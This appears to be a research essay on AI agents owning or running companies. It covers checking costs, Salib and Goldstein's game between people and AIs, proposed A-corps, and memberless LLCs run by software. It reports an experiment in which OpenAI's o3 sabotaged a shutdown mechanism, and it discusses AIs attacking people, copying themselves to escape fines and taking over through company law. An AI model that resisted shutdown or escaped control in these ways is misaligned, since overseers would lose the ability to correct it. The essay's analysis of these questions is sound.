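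The dispute between Christiano and Critch over alignment and coordination is partly about words. Christiano calls the drifting chief executive misaligned, while Critch calls it mostly aligned but caught in a bad situation. They are also explaining different things. Misalignment explains why a company would harm its own shareholders, and Christiano seems right that competition alone cannot explain this. Failed coordination explains why the shareholders would knowingly put up with a poorly aligned system. Critch accepted that his story would lose most of its plausibility if people solved either alignment or coordination.

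How much weight to give each depends on how long it takes directors to review the company's automated decisions. If they can review a week of decisions in an afternoon, a competitor gains almost nothing by skipping the review. But if a proper review takes months, the competitor gains a lot, and only a rule that binds every firm will keep the reviews going.

### What it costs to check the machines

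Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, build a model of the whole economy around this price. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most kinds of mental work about as well as people.) They compare two costs for every task:

- Cost to automate = difficulty of the task ÷ computing power
- Cost to check = checker's wage × time until the result is known ÷ checker's experience

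A firm automates a task when that costs less than paying a person, and it checks the result when checking costs less than the amount it is willing to spend on safety. If task difficulty runs evenly from 0 to 1, a person's wage is 0.5 and computing power is 1, machines take over the easier half of all tasks. If computing power doubles, they take over all of them. The formula for checking doesn't include computing power, so human checking gets no cheaper as the machines improve.

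Time matters in that formula because whoever signs off a decision has to answer for it until the outcome is known. If the delivery firm's agents quote a wrong price, a shop complains the next day, but it might take five years to find out that they put a depot in the wrong place. For the same checker, the depot decision costs about 1,800 times as much to check as the quote. Experience helps, because an expert can often foresee how a decision will turn out. But if pay rises faster than skill, hiring better experts makes checking more expensive.

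As computing gets cheaper, there are more and more tasks that machines can do for almost nothing but that are too expensive to check. The model by Catalini and colleagues counts machine work as useful output only if people can check it, so human attention limits growth. They disagree with a model by the economist Pascual Restrepo, in which growth continues once machines do all the essential work and people "won't be missed".

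If they are right, people do more in the economy than own and buy. People decide what they want, machines carry it out, and people check the result and accept liability for it. People also settle conflicts between aims that no single measure can capture, and work on problems that have no data yet. Others sell work that buyers value because a person does it, such as live theatre.

None of these jobs is safe. Checkers learn their trade by doing ordinary work, which machines take over first. In the model, experience settles at the amount of work and deliberate practice people do, divided by the rate at which skills fade. If the total of work and practice falls by half, experience eventually halves and the cost of checking doubles. The supply of future experts already seems to be shrinking. Catalini and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Erik Brynjolfsson and others that found a 16% relative fall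 in employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI. The experts who remain also train their replacements, because every correction they make becomes data for the next system.

Firms may stop checking machines' work well before they run out of people to check it, because a firm that skips the checks keeps the savings while customers and the public bear much of the damage. The model calculates the damage by multiplying the amount of machine work by the share that nobody checks and by how far the machines have drifted from what people want. With 1,000 units of work, 40% unchecked and a drift of 10%, the damage is 40 units. If the unchecked share rises to 80% and the drift to 30%, the damage is 240 units.

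At first, lost work looks like real output. For example, software may pass its tests but contain a security hole, or an investment fund may report steady gains while taking a small risk of ruin. The work still uses up electricity, equipment and money, which leaves less for households to consume or invest. Catalini and colleagues call the result a "Hollow Economy", in which measured output soars but people get little from it. Much of the economy could stop serving people in this way even if people still owned every company, machines owned nothing and no closed loop formed.

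Firms could use one AI system to check another, which costs very little. Catalini and colleagues warn that similar systems tend to miss the same mistakes, which would give people at the firm a false sense of security. They assume that this effect is large but do not measure it. In their model, unchecked work adds nothing to useful output even when it is good, which is harsh, since people rely every day on things that nobody has inspected closely. They accept that some results, such as mathematical proofs, are far easier to check than to produce. If AI systems built differently could catch most of each other's errors, human attention would no longer hold back growth. Owners would gain, but people who check work for a living would lose their jobs.

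The remedies they propose fit Critch's account of the boards quite well. Strict liability or compulsory insurance would make firms pay for the harm their unchecked systems cause, so skipping the checks would save them less. Competitors would face the same rule, so a firm would no longer lose business by being careful. The proposals also include better tools for inspecting what AI agents do, and simulated practice to replace the junior jobs.

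### Income without control

Shareholders had trouble checking on the people who ran their companies long before AI. In *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932), the lawyer Adolf Berle and the economist Gardiner Means argued that shares in the largest American corporations were spread among so many people that shareholders no longer controlled the companies, though they still had a claim to the earnings. Professional managers held control, often while owning very little of the stock.

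This happens even when every shareholder is sensible. Suppose a $10,000 investigation would uncover bad management and raise a company's value by $100 million. A shareholder who owns 0.001% of the company would gain $1,000, so paying for the investigation alone would leave them $9,000 worse off. If every stake is that small, nobody investigates, even though the shareholders together would gain 10,000 times what the investigation cost.

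Yet shareholders have gone on collecting dividends and capital gains for most of a century since Berle and Means wrote. That is probably the best evidence that people can remain owners of businesses they don't run. It also suggests that owners don't need to understand a company in detail, as long as they have a few basic powers that work when things go badly. A majority can vote out the directors, an unhappy investor can sell, and a court can order managers to pay for a breach of duty. Some of these powers might work better on AI agents than on people, because a board can replace its agents with a rival's product without paying severance.

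Index funds further separate people from the companies they invest in. An index fund buys shares in every company on a list, such as the S&P 500. Its customers own a slice of the fund and receive the returns, but its managers normally cast the votes. The fund can't threaten to sell its shares in a badly run company while that company stays on the list, and it has little to gain from improving a company that rival funds also hold. However, a few large fund managers can act together far more easily than a million small investors, and if they insisted on human oversight of AI agents, boards would have to listen. If fund managers let AI systems do the voting too, their customers would still receive the income but would have almost no say in how the companies are run.

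A high share price also doesn't mean that a company is good for its owners. A participant in the exchange between Christiano and Critch pointed out that a company's pollution can make a shareholder who lives nearby ill, and that this harm can outweigh what they gain from the shares. In *Ascended Economy?*, Alexander suggests that an automated company told to maximize shareholder value might hack the stock market and set its own share price to infinity, or accept the deaths of its shareholders, because its instructions cover only the value of their shares.

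The managers Berle and Means described were human, so they could go to prison and they cared what other people thought of them. Most also owned some shares. If AI agents replace such managers, the restraints have to come from somewhere else, such as the way the agents are built, a power to switch them off, or a court that can seize the company's assets. The sisters who gave up control of their delivery firm have no such powers, so they could do nothing if its agents spent the whole $150,000 on new vans every year.

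## Whether machines should be allowed property and companies of their own

If the delivery firm's agents break the law, a court can fine the firm, and the sisters bear the loss. The court can't take anything from the agents, because they own nothing. Some legal scholars think this makes AI systems dangerous, and they want the law to let them hold property or run companies designed for them. Their opponents answer that owning property would give machines what they need to take over the economy.

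In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), the law professor Salib and the philosopher Goldstein make the most detailed case for giving AI systems such rights. They propose that capable AI systems should be able to make contracts, own property and sue those who harm them, as companies already can. The purpose is to protect people, so the argument does not depend on AI systems being conscious or deserving anything.

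### Why both sides would attack

Salib and Goldstein consider AI systems whose goals differ somewhat from people's and which can plan around what others will do. These systems are powerful enough to have some chance of escaping human control, but not enough to be sure of winning a fight.

Under current law, an AI agent is its maker's property. A company whose AI shares 40% of its goals would rather run one that shares 80%, so the company has a reason to delete or retrain the old AI. Either would stop the old AI from pursuing its own goals, which gives it a reason to resist. Police and governments would side with the company, so the AI also has a reason to disable them. The company gains from replacing the old AI, but everyone shares the risk of retaliation.

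Salib and Goldstein model this as a game between two players, people and AIs. Each can attack the other or ignore it. An attack is anything that permanently stops the other side from pursuing its goals, so shutting down an AI counts as one.

| | People attack | People ignore the AIs |
|---|---|---|
| **AIs attack** | AIs 1,000; people 1,000 | AIs 5,000; people 0 |
| **AIs ignore people** | AIs 0; people 5,000 | AIs 3,000; people 3,000 |

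If people attack, the AIs get 1,000 by attacking too and nothing by holding off. If people hold off, the AIs get 5,000 by attacking and only 3,000 by holding off too. The AIs do better by attacking in both cases, and the same is true for people. So both sides attack and end up with 1,000 each, although they would have had 3,000 each if both had held off. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

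Only the order of the numbers matters. It reflects the assumptions that a successful attacker gets everything that survives, that fighting destroys a lot, and that striking first is much better than being struck. If a surprise attack brought less than 3,000, perhaps because the victim could still hit back, two sides that trusted each other could live in peace without any new rights. Salib and Goldstein accept that other games might fit, and they chose this one partly because it is the hardest to escape. The table also assumes that the AIs have a real chance of winning, so it doesn't apply to a company that can reliably switch its system off.

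Threatening the AIs with punishment would not help, because an AI that already expects its owner to delete it has nothing more to lose by breaking the law.

Giving AIs a right not to be deleted would not be enough either. People would still make the AIs work for them, though they would treat them less harshly. In the example, people give up 1,500 of their 5,000 to AIs that obey. The AIs prefer 1,500 to the 1,000 they would get by fighting, and people prefer the remaining 3,500 to the 3,000 they would get by leaving the AIs alone. This works only if people hand over more than 1,000 and keep more than 3,000, so there must be more than 4,000 to divide. If a surprise attack were worth 3,999, no right of this kind could prevent conflict. Every concession also leaves people with less, so the AIs would have reason to doubt that people would stick to it.

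### Many small trades

A contract is different because both sides gain from it. In Salib and Goldstein's example, a buyer and a seller each start with something they value at 1 and, if they trade, end with something they value at 3. Without courts, whoever delivers or pays first may get nothing back, so nobody trades. Courts remove the reason to cheat by making anyone who does pay damages.

A peace treaty between people and AIs would be unenforceable, because no court would be left to act if one side destroyed the other. But courts can enforce small deals, such as an AI designing a vaccine in return for computing time to use as it likes. For such deals to be worth making, the AI must own what it earns, or its maker could take the computing time back. It must also be able to sue anyone who damages it, or people could dictate terms by threatening to destroy it.

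One trade brings each side 3, compared with 5,000 for a successful surprise attack. But the two sides can trade repeatedly, while an attack ends the game. At one trade a day, each side would earn 5,001 after 1,667 trades, or about four and a half years.

This calculation makes peace look easier than it is. In the model, a side that attacks late ends up with 5,000 in total, as if it had lost all its earlier earnings. A real attacker would keep those earnings, and trade would have made its victim richer too. Peace therefore depends on how many trades remain whenever one side considers attacking.

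Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, which gives less weight to later gains, and say that including it would generally just raise the number of trades needed. That is true only if the discount is small. If every trade has the same chance of being the last, the expected gain from trading is 3 divided by that chance. This falls below the 5,000 needed to deter an attack once the chance exceeds 0.06%, which at one trade a day means about a one-in-five chance each year that trade will end. So an AI that expected people to withdraw its rights within a few years would still have a reason to attack.

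Even if trade is worth more than an attack, a side that expects to be attacked still does better by fighting. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that both peace and war are stable outcomes in their final model. Peace requires less trust when trade is worth more. If lasting trade is worth 6,000 to the AIs, they should keep the peace only if they think people are at least 50% likely to do the same. If it is worth 10,000, a chance of about 17% is enough.

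For this reason, Salib and Goldstein would grant the rights early, as soon as AI systems can use them to their own benefit. People could take everything a weak AI produces, so giving up that power before they have to would be some evidence that they intend to keep trading with stronger systems.

Salib and Goldstein also cite evidence that trade makes people more peaceful. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have long traded have less religious conflict, and Israelis who were given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. But in these cases neither side could copy itself or become far more capable within a few years. Salib and Goldstein themselves mention the First World War as a possible case of a country attacking a rival before the rival grew stronger, and the countries that fought it had traded heavily with each other.

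### How long machines would gain from trade

The argument works only as long as people have something to sell. At first people would own nearly everything, so AIs could buy computers and land from them. Once the AIs had bought what they wanted, people would have to sell their labor instead.

Salib and Goldstein expect AIs to eventually become better than people at every task, but they think people and AIs could still trade because of comparative advantage. They give the example of Alice, a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own taxes in half an hour. Betty, an accountant, needs an hour and charges $300. Although Alice is faster, she hires Betty because half an hour of her own time is worth $500.

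Because an AI can copy itself, its work would be limited by something other than time, such as computer chips or energy. If chips were scarce, it might pay people to look after its servers and save the chips for work it valued more. This could remain true however capable the AI became, because people don't need advanced chips to live. But people do need energy, and if that were scarce, Salib and Goldstein write, the AI would have a strong incentive to seize the power supply and "let humans starve in the dark".

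So whether people stay safe depends on which resource is scarcest, and that could change. Data centres need both chips and electricity. A chip shortage might protect people for ten years, until new factories opened and electricity became the limit. Salib and Goldstein suggest that a powerful AI might solve the electricity shortage by helping to build fusion reactors. It might, but it would also have to prefer building them to taking the power people already use.

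### The case against machine property

The most obvious objection is that an AI with money could buy computing power, weapons or political influence until it no longer needed people. Salib and Goldstein reply that a moderately powerful AI without rights would attack anyway, so giving it rights would at worst delay a war. They admit that a later war could be worse, because the AI might by then be too strong to beat.

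This reply relies on the payoff table, which assumes that AIs without rights and people will fight each other. Anyone who thinks companies can control such systems, or governments can stop companies from building them, has little reason to accept it. Salib and Goldstein say a ban on building dangerous systems might be wise if it were feasible, but they see political and practical obstacles and doubt that governments would manage it.

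To limit the risk, they would attach duties to the rights. An AI could not buy weapons or political influence, or improve its own abilities without human oversight, and it might have to report how it used its computing power. They would also deny AIs the right to privacy and to copy themselves freely. Ordinary damages for breaking these duties would be too low, because an AI that secretly made itself stronger might not have harmed anyone yet. The penalty would have to reflect how much power the AI stood to gain.

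These duties require AIs that are too strong for their owners to control but weak enough for regulators to inspect and punish. Salib and Goldstein would say that an AI with a profitable business has a reason to cooperate with inspectors, while one awaiting deletion does not. That is plausible for an AI that expects to profit for a long time, but less so for one that could soon become strong enough to ignore the inspectors.

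People could also give AIs more to lose from an attack. Even an off switch that worked only some of the time would deter an attacker. Salib and Goldstein suggest a system that would cripple the production of advanced chips if AIs took over, which would hurt the AIs much more than it would hurt people.

A bigger problem is that the model counts only violence as failure. Like the automated charity in the previous section, an AI that kept every contract, obeyed every rule and reinvested nearly all its earnings could come to own most of the economy without attacking anyone. The model treats this as a success, because both sides have earned more than they could have by fighting. But the AI would still dominate the economy through ownership, and the people who lost their share might find it hard to get back.

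The timing of the rights makes this worse. Salib and Goldstein are not very worried about granting them too early, because they expect people to unite and withdraw the rights if an AI does something very frightening. But AIs could buy up the economy peacefully, without doing anything frightening. As their share of wealth grew, more people would earn a living by trading with them and would have a reason to defend the AIs' rights.

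Wealth could give AIs political power even if they never got the vote. Salib and Goldstein take no firm position on political rights for AIs, but they point out that foreign companies and immigrants often own property in countries where they can't vote, and that governments rarely tax them so heavily that their property becomes worthless. This suggests that AIs could manage without political rights, but it doesn't show that governments could keep them out of politics, since companies can't vote either and still spend heavily on lobbying.

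Some philosophers favour rights for the sake of the AIs themselves, in case they can suffer. Salib and Goldstein prefer not to rely on this argument, because scientists don't agree on what makes a being conscious, and people have a poor record of making sacrifices for animals that clearly do suffer. They add that freedom to make contracts might do more for an AI's welfare than protective rules would, because the AI could choose what to pursue. They also say that overriding AI rights to protect people would be less serious than overriding human rights, but that claim is much harder to defend if AIs have lives that can go well or badly.

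### Who answers for an AI agent

A government that gave AI agents rights or duties would need to know which agent it was dealing with. Hadfield and Koh (2025) point out in *An Economy of AI Agents* that markets have always depended on some official way of telling people apart. The Chinese state of Qin imposed surnames as early as the fourth century BC, partly so that it could collect taxes. Companies today have to register before they can use the courts, but there is no comparable system for AI agents.

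One option is to register each agent to a person or company that must answer for everything it does. But the law rarely holds people responsible for things they could not have foreseen or prevented. This problem grows as instructions get broader. A user who tells an agent to make a million dollars may have no idea how it will try.

The other option is to make the agent a legal person with assets of its own, which a court could seize to pay its debts. Hadfield and Koh don't choose between the two. They mainly argue that governments have to design such institutions deliberately, because the existing ones were built for people.

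Hadfield and Koh also ask how long an agent's record should last. If trading partners can see that an agent once broke a contract, they can refuse to deal with it, so agents have a reason to behave. But a permanent record could bar an agent from trading forever because of one accident, and agents might learn to erase or fake their records. Governments might require agents to have a licence for risky work, such as law, finance or running a power grid, as they do for human professionals. Hadfield and Koh raise the possibility that some agents are too dangerous to be allowed into markets.

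An economic model by Jeffrey Ely and Balázs Szentes, which Hadfield and Koh summarize, suggests that human consumption could fall to zero. Machines in the model can produce either goods for people or more machines. Some are "mutants" that tend to multiply faster than one for one. Because buyers can't reliably tell these from the others, the mutants spread until machines produce only more machines.

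This happens without an attack and without any machine owning property. It resembles the closed loop of steel and mining robots, but the cause here is a lack of information. A registry of names would not prevent it, because buyers would need to know how each machine behaves, which is much harder to certify.

### A company that people own and AI agents run

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) combines the two options. It proposes a new kind of company, the algorithmic corporation or "A-corp", which would be a legal person run by AI agents but would have to be owned by identifiable people. The company would hold the rights, not the agents, so the proposal is more cautious than the one in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, although the two papers share two authors.

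They explain the need for it with a story set in 2030. Someone lets an AI assistant speed up their home internet. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's models and sends out a group of small, cheap agents to examine nearby networks. Three months later, the FBI arrives because the home network has been using a defence contractor's access points. The small agents no longer exist, and nobody can work out which AI made the decision.

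Arbel and colleagues distinguish two kinds of identity for AI agents. "Thin" identity links each act to a person who may have to answer for it, much as banks must know who their customers are. "Thick" identity shows which agents are working together towards the same goals. They think the law needs both, because people can't foresee or supervise everything their agents do. When a shop worker commits a murder, the law can punish the worker and not only the shop.

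Punishment has to fall on the right agent, though. They imagine identical twins, Anna and Betty, in a town that always blames Anna. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna will never deter Betty. If each twin is happy as long as one of them gets her way, punishing either one alone is useless, and the law has to treat them as a single offender.

It is hard to know which kind of twins a group of AI agents resembles. Two copies of one model may work for rival customers, and models from different companies may work together. Arbel and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment by Palisade Research, an AI safety group, in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 trials. Models that resisted shutdown did so more often when told that the computer held their only copy. So for at least some models, whether shutdown counts as a loss seems to depend partly on whether other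 copies exist.

The A-corp avoids settling this by using a digital certificate. The owner gives an AI manager a secret key, which the manager uses to issue limited passes to other agents. One agent might be allowed to inspect network settings, and another to spend up to $100. Before accepting an instruction, a bank or supplier checks that the pass is genuine and covers the transaction, but it doesn't need to know which model is using the pass. Banks and office software already use similar technology.

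Whatever an agent does with a valid pass counts as the company's act, even if the manager would have objected. The company can't claim that the agent exceeded its authority, as an employer sometimes can. The signatures also link each transaction to the key and then to the registered owner. This improves on the LLC, since many US states let an LLC's owners stay anonymous.

But only signed acts leave a trail. An agent has to sign to buy a van because the seller insists on it, though it could get onto a neighbour's network without permission and sign nothing. An agent could therefore hide an act by not using its pass, and under the proposal the law would not treat that act as the company's. To close this gap, governments would have to stop agents from operating outside A-corps. Arbel and colleagues think it may eventually be wise to require A-corps for all capable agents, and they suggest enforcing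 such rules through things agents need, such as computing power and access to US markets.

### How a group of agents might come to act as one

Arbel and colleagues claim that A-corps would sort AI agents into groups with shared goals, without any official having to identify those goals. Agents need money and computing power whatever their goals, and the A-corp would own both. A manager that gave wide powers to an agent with other goals could lose everything and would have no legal remedy, so it would have a strong reason to guard the key, test new agents and check their work.

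For example, an agent told to book a flight to Istanbul might get help from one that is trying to book a flight to Copenhagen. The first agent could start by letting the second compare taxi fares to the airport, and allow it to spend money only after it had proved reliable. Managers would sometimes misjudge how far to trust another agent. Companies whose managers made serious or frequent mistakes would waste their money and fail, so in the long run most surviving A-corps would act as if they had one set of goals.

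This argument has some merit, because human companies face the same pressures and usually manage to act as one. But some of their employees embezzle, and their departments work against each other, sometimes for decades. AI agents may be easier to monitor than people, but a group of them can change much faster than any human staff. A badly organized A-corp might do a great deal of damage before it went bankrupt.

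A company can act as one and still break the law. If it does so efficiently, it will outlast an honest rival unless courts catch it often enough and fine it heavily enough. The law professor Lynn LoPucki has argued for banning algorithms from running businesses because they would be useful mostly for crime. Arbel and colleagues argue instead that A-corps would help prevent wrongdoing. Who is right depends largely on whether fines would work.

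### Whether fines can deter a machine

The objection that punishment works only on those with something to lose applies most strongly to an AI that owns nothing and expects to be deleted. The A-corp gives its agents something to lose, because if the company pays damages, the agents that run it have less money and computing power to pursue their goals. They don't need to fear punishment or care about the law, as long as they take this loss into account.

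Arbel and colleagues have put a simulation online in which language models change their behaviour as the legal penalties change. Hadfield and Koh are more cautious, citing several experiments in which models chose as a textbook economic agent would, but also work that questions whether models have stable preferences. In one set of tests published in 2025, almost all the models did barely better than guessing on problems about maximizing profit. Newer models are probably much better at such problems, which would make them respond more reliably to fines but also make them better at working out when a fine is worth paying.

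Suppose the sisters' delivery firm is an A-corp with $150,000 in assets. Its agents could save $50,000 by skipping brake inspections, at a 10% risk of a crash that does $2 million of damage. The expected damage is $200,000, so the firm ought to inspect the brakes. But it can't lose more than the $150,000 it has, so its expected loss from a crash is only $15,000. Skipping the inspections leaves it $35,000 better off on average.

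Ordinary companies have the same problem, though their human managers might also worry about prison, or about killing someone. Arbel and colleagues would keep limited liability, partly to encourage people to use A-corps, but would let courts hold the owners liable if a company had too little money for the risks it took. They would accept full liability for owners if experience showed it was necessary. Catalini and colleagues recommend compulsory insurance, which would be another remedy because an insurer would charge the firm more for skipping inspections.

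Fines also deter only agents whose goals extend far enough into the future for a fine to affect them. If an agent's only aim is to finish a delivery round by tonight, a lawsuit next year can't interfere with it. The manager that issued its pass may have longer-term aims, and then the threat works through the manager. But if no agent in the company plans beyond this month, a fine will deter only the human owner.

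An agent might also try to escape by copying itself to another computer. Arbel and colleagues compare such a copy to DNA in a test tube, which can do nothing until someone provides what it needs to grow. Without a company of its own, the copy could not pay for computing power. This would be a strong safeguard if every data centre and payment system required a certificate, but the copy could keep running if even a few did not, or if it could steal computing power.

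The A-corp answers the objection well for everyday wrongs, such as fraud or careless driving, when the company is well funded and its managers plan ahead. It does not deter an AI that could defeat the courts, because no one could make it pay the fine. The only deterrents these proposals offer against such an AI are the risk of losing the fight and the value of continued trade with people.

### What human ownership would guarantee

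The rule that people must own every A-corp is meant to keep someone accountable, but it would also prevent the delivery firm's fourth step, in which nobody owns the company or its profits. If AI agents could hold property only through A-corps, machines could not own most of the economy in their own right.

It might not prevent the third step, where people own a company but can't direct it. Arbel and colleagues expect an A-corp's goals to match those of its senior AI managers, and the holder of the main key could spend the company's money as it liked. It could even compensate other agents by letting them use some of the company's computing power for their own purposes. The sisters would still control the firm if they could cancel the key whenever they wanted. Otherwise, they might be the registered owners of a company that never paid them anything.

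Competition could make this worse. It is supposed to weed out badly organized A-corps, but it also favours those that keep their resources, so companies whose owners lived off the dividends would lose ground to companies that paid out little or nothing.

The risk of gradual disempowerment therefore depends more on the rules about who can cancel the key and who can demand a dividend than on the certificate. A law could give every owner both powers and forbid owners to sign either away. A public register showing who owned what would also help governments tax A-corps and share out the proceeds, but it would not give them a reason to do so, and Kulveit and colleagues doubt that they would have one.

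## Whether company law already allows a company that no person controls

A rule that AI-run companies must have human owners would achieve little if AI agents could use an ordinary company instead. Shawn Bayern has argued since 2014 that AI agents can already do this in much of the United States. On his reading, the two sisters would need only a few pages of paperwork, and no new law, to turn their delivery firm into a company that no person owns or directs. If he is right, governments that want to prevent this will have to rewrite their company statutes or control such companies from outside.

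### How to leave an LLC with no members

*Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* (Bayern 2019) describes a four-step method for creating a company that no person controls. A founder registers an LLC and becomes its only member. The founder then has the company adopt an operating agreement that requires it to do whatever a particular piece of software decides. Next, the founder transfers to the company the machines that run the software and any rights in the code. Finally, the founder resigns. The company then has no members, but its agreement still requires it to follow the software's decisions.

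Delaware lets members hand their powers only to "persons", but Bayern's method avoids this rule because nobody appoints the software to a position. *Autonomous Legal Entities are Already Possible Under American Law* compares the arrangement to a business that pays its owners by a formula so complex that only a computer can work it out. The result is binding because the owners agreed that it would be, even though the formula isn't a manager. An agreement could make software's choice of which vans to buy binding in the same way.

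The software therefore only needs to produce output that a court can verify, and doesn't have to be intelligent. Bayern thinks an online broker of storage space would be enough, or an escrow program, which holds a buyer's money until the seller delivers. The company also needs some way to answer a lawsuit, because a court can rule against a defendant that never responds. The founder could arrange this in advance by hiring a lawyer whose only power is to defend the company.

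The method removes only internal control. As Bayern points out, the state can still regulate, sue or dissolve the company.

### Why a court might refuse

Matthew Scherer, Bayern's main opponent on the legal question, argues that a company stops being an LLC once its last member leaves. New York's statute defines an LLC as an organization "of one or more persons", and Delaware's definition is similar.

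Bayern replies that this argument relies too heavily on a definition. The Uniform Law Commission, which writes model statutes for the states, has told its drafters since 1953 to keep operative rules out of definitions. New York's definition applies unless the context requires otherwise, and another section of the statute provides for companies that have lost all their members. Virginia lets people form an LLC before it has any members and sets no default deadline for adding one.

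These examples show that a company can exist without members, but not that it can do so forever. Lawmakers allowed it so that lawyers could register "shelf" companies in advance and keep them until a client needs one. Bayern accepts that a shelf company is different from one run by software, though he says most of Scherer's textual arguments would count against both.

A more serious obstacle is that statutes dissolve companies that go too long without a member. More than twenty states base their LLC law on a model act under which a company dissolves after 90 consecutive days without one. Bayern answers that this is a default rule, which the operating agreement can replace. The act lists the dissolution rules that an agreement can't change, and the 90-day rule is not among them. New York allows 180 days "or such other period" as the agreement provides.

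A judge could read the New York wording less generously. The period that begins when the last member leaves seems meant for finding a new one, and a judge might not accept a thousand years for that purpose. Bayern's fallback argument is that dissolution doesn't end a company at once. It begins a winding-up, which can take years and during which the company can still sell property, collect debts and go to court. Software might run that process too. But a company that is winding up is supposed to be closing its business, so this would only delay the delivery firm's closure.

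Scherer objects more broadly that law exists to order human affairs, and that courts would call a company without humans absurd. Bayern asks how the question would ever reach a court. He imagines a robot-run LLC that buys a house for $350,000. Eight months later, when the house is worth $390,000, the neighbours learn that the LLC owns it. It isn't clear what they could sue for, since nobody has harmed them. Nor is it clear whether, if a court dissolved the company, the seller should get the house back and also keep the money. Bayern adds that lawyers once considered the one-person company a loophole but now take it for granted.

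But Bayern chose an easy case. Suppose one of the delivery firm's vans injures a cyclist and the firm can't pay. The cyclist's lawyer will look for somebody else to sue, and may well argue that a firm without members was never entitled to limited liability. The sisters' heirs might also try to claim the firm, since it makes $150,000 a year and has no owner. In either case, someone with a real grievance would give a judge a practical reason to examine the firm's paperwork closely. Bayern replies that courts should deal with the harm and leave the company's form alone, as they do with ordinary LLCs that people abuse. That may be good policy, but it is a prediction about judges that he bases on statutes and legal history, not on a ruling about a company of this kind.

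### Companies that own each other, and members who can't act

Bayern doesn't need to win the argument about memberless companies, because he has two other methods that keep some members on paper.

In one of them, the founder sets up two LLCs, makes each a member of the other, and then leaves both, so that each company has a member but neither has a human one. This is a small version of Manfred Macx's network in *Accelerando*, except that there is no company at the top for anyone to sell. Ordinary US corporations can't do this as easily, because their statutes bar a shareholder from voting its shares in a company that controls it. LLC statutes typically have no such rule, and the two companies would never need to vote anyway.

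The other method keeps human members but makes it almost impossible for them to act. Bayern imagines an LLC with 1,000 members, strangers to each other, who each receive a small fee for joining. Any new decision or change to the operating agreement needs 990 of them to agree. The founder also pays 20 of them to promise to vote against everything. If they keep the promise, no proposal can get more than 980 votes, so the members cannot overrule the software.

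A less dramatic version needs only four people who support the project. They all stay on as members, require unanimous consent for any interference with the software, and promise each other not to interfere. This company isn't strictly autonomous, because the four could still take back control if they all agreed. But it is much more secure than a company with one remaining member, who could rewrite the agreement at any time and take the money.

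These methods share a weakness with ordinary shareholders' agreements, because a member of a deadlocked company can ask a court to dissolve it. Bayern says judges very rarely grant such requests because they don't like to destroy a working business. The 20 paid objectors might also change their minds if the company became rich enough.

Only one state has to accept a memberless LLC, because under the internal affairs doctrine, US courts apply the law of the state where a company is registered to questions about its internal governance. If Virginia recognized such an LLC, for example, a court in Ohio would normally treat it as a valid company. Bayern also thinks the authorities would seldom find out that an LLC had no members, because operating agreements are private and a founder could put a false name in the member's place.

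### LoPucki's case that governments could not stop it

LoPucki (2018), in *Algorithmic Entities*, accepts Bayern's claim that software can control an LLC, and is horrified by it. Bayern postpones discussing the dangers of such companies, but LoPucki thinks human survival may depend on rejecting the premises of Bayern's argument.

He believes that fiction and scholarship about AI takeover had mostly not explained how it would happen, and that companies provide a way. A company gives an algorithm an identity, so people can do business with it without learning what it is, and it can build up wealth through ordinary trade. The algorithm also gets more than the basic powers that Bayern is concerned with, because US courts have extended to companies some constitutional protection of speech, including spending on political campaigns, and protection from unreasonable searches. An algorithm in charge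 of one company could register more companies and put other algorithms in charge of them. Bayern has compared legal personhood to fire, because anyone who has it can pass it on.

LoPucki names four features of company law that make this hard to prevent. One is the number of legal forms open to algorithms, which he argues can lawfully have exclusive control of American LLCs and of most other kinds of company in most countries. A legislature that barred algorithms from controlling LLCs would therefore still leave them many other legal forms to use.

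Companies can also move their registration. If one state banned control by algorithms, the delivery firm could re-register in a state that hadn't, while its vans, depot and customers stayed where they were.

Governments also don't know who controls the companies they register, so they can't tell whether any person does. LoPucki writes that most US states sell anonymous companies.

The last feature is charter competition, the rivalry between states or countries to attract company registrations. Registrations bring in fees, so states have a reason to offer rules that companies like. In 1993 the law professor Roberta Romano called this competition "the genius of American corporate law", and LoPucki says most scholars still agree with her. They usually defend it by arguing that company law affects only the relations between a company, its managers and its shareholders, who all chose to take part.

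LoPucki answers that company law also settles who may control a company, what the public can find out about it, and how well the police can investigate it, all of which affect people who never chose to take part, such as the cyclist. Because companies would prefer no regulation and can choose their regulator, he expects the competition to end with "no meaningful regulation at all". He thinks this competition and the ease of moving make it virtually impossible for any one government to keep algorithms out.

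The prediction that competition for company registrations will lead to rules allowing algorithms to run companies is too strong. Delaware, the most successful competitor, still requires the directors of its corporations to be human. It may have kept the rule because human managers have so far chosen where to register, and few of them want to make themselves unnecessary. If so, competition will change the rule only if somebody who pays registration fees asks for the change.

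### Why LoPucki expects harmful uses first

LoPucki thinks companies run by algorithms would prosper first, and most, in crime and other antisocial activity, because they have a comparative advantage there. In honest business, they would compete with human-run companies that customers already trust. The risk of arrest is a major deterrent for human criminals, but an algorithm has no body to arrest, and punishment doesn't deter it. It can also copy itself and sacrifice some of the copies.

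The argument explains why such a company would be good at crime, but not who would set one up. A criminal who wants money has no reason to give away the business that earns it. The same software would work just as well if he kept control, and a false name would hide him almost as well as resigning would. So the likely founders are people who want to cause harm and don't care about profit, or AI systems acting for themselves. Both are worrying, but they are rarer than ordinary criminals.

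LoPucki also has to assume that algorithms can support themselves. He points to programs that beat the best human players at chess, the quiz show *Jeopardy!* and Go, and says most commentators believe equally sophisticated programs could run profitable businesses. Those commentators had proposed online storage, bicycle rental and vending machines. Winning at Go was poor evidence that a program could run a business, because a Go program always knows the rules and whose turn it is, while a vending business has to deal with broken machines and suppliers who don't deliver.

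Even so, his point about punishment survives, because a company without people in it has nobody to send to prison.

### Rules that keep a person in the company

Several American laws seem to stand in the way of Bayern and LoPucki. They turn out to do less than one might expect.

Delaware's rule that directors must be human is the firmest, but it doesn't apply to shareholders. A memberless LLC run by software could own every share of a Delaware corporation, and so choose and dismiss its directors. The directors could still refuse an unlawful order, resign or call the police, and a court could make them pay damages for a breach of duty. These safeguards are useful, but they don't amount to human control of the company.

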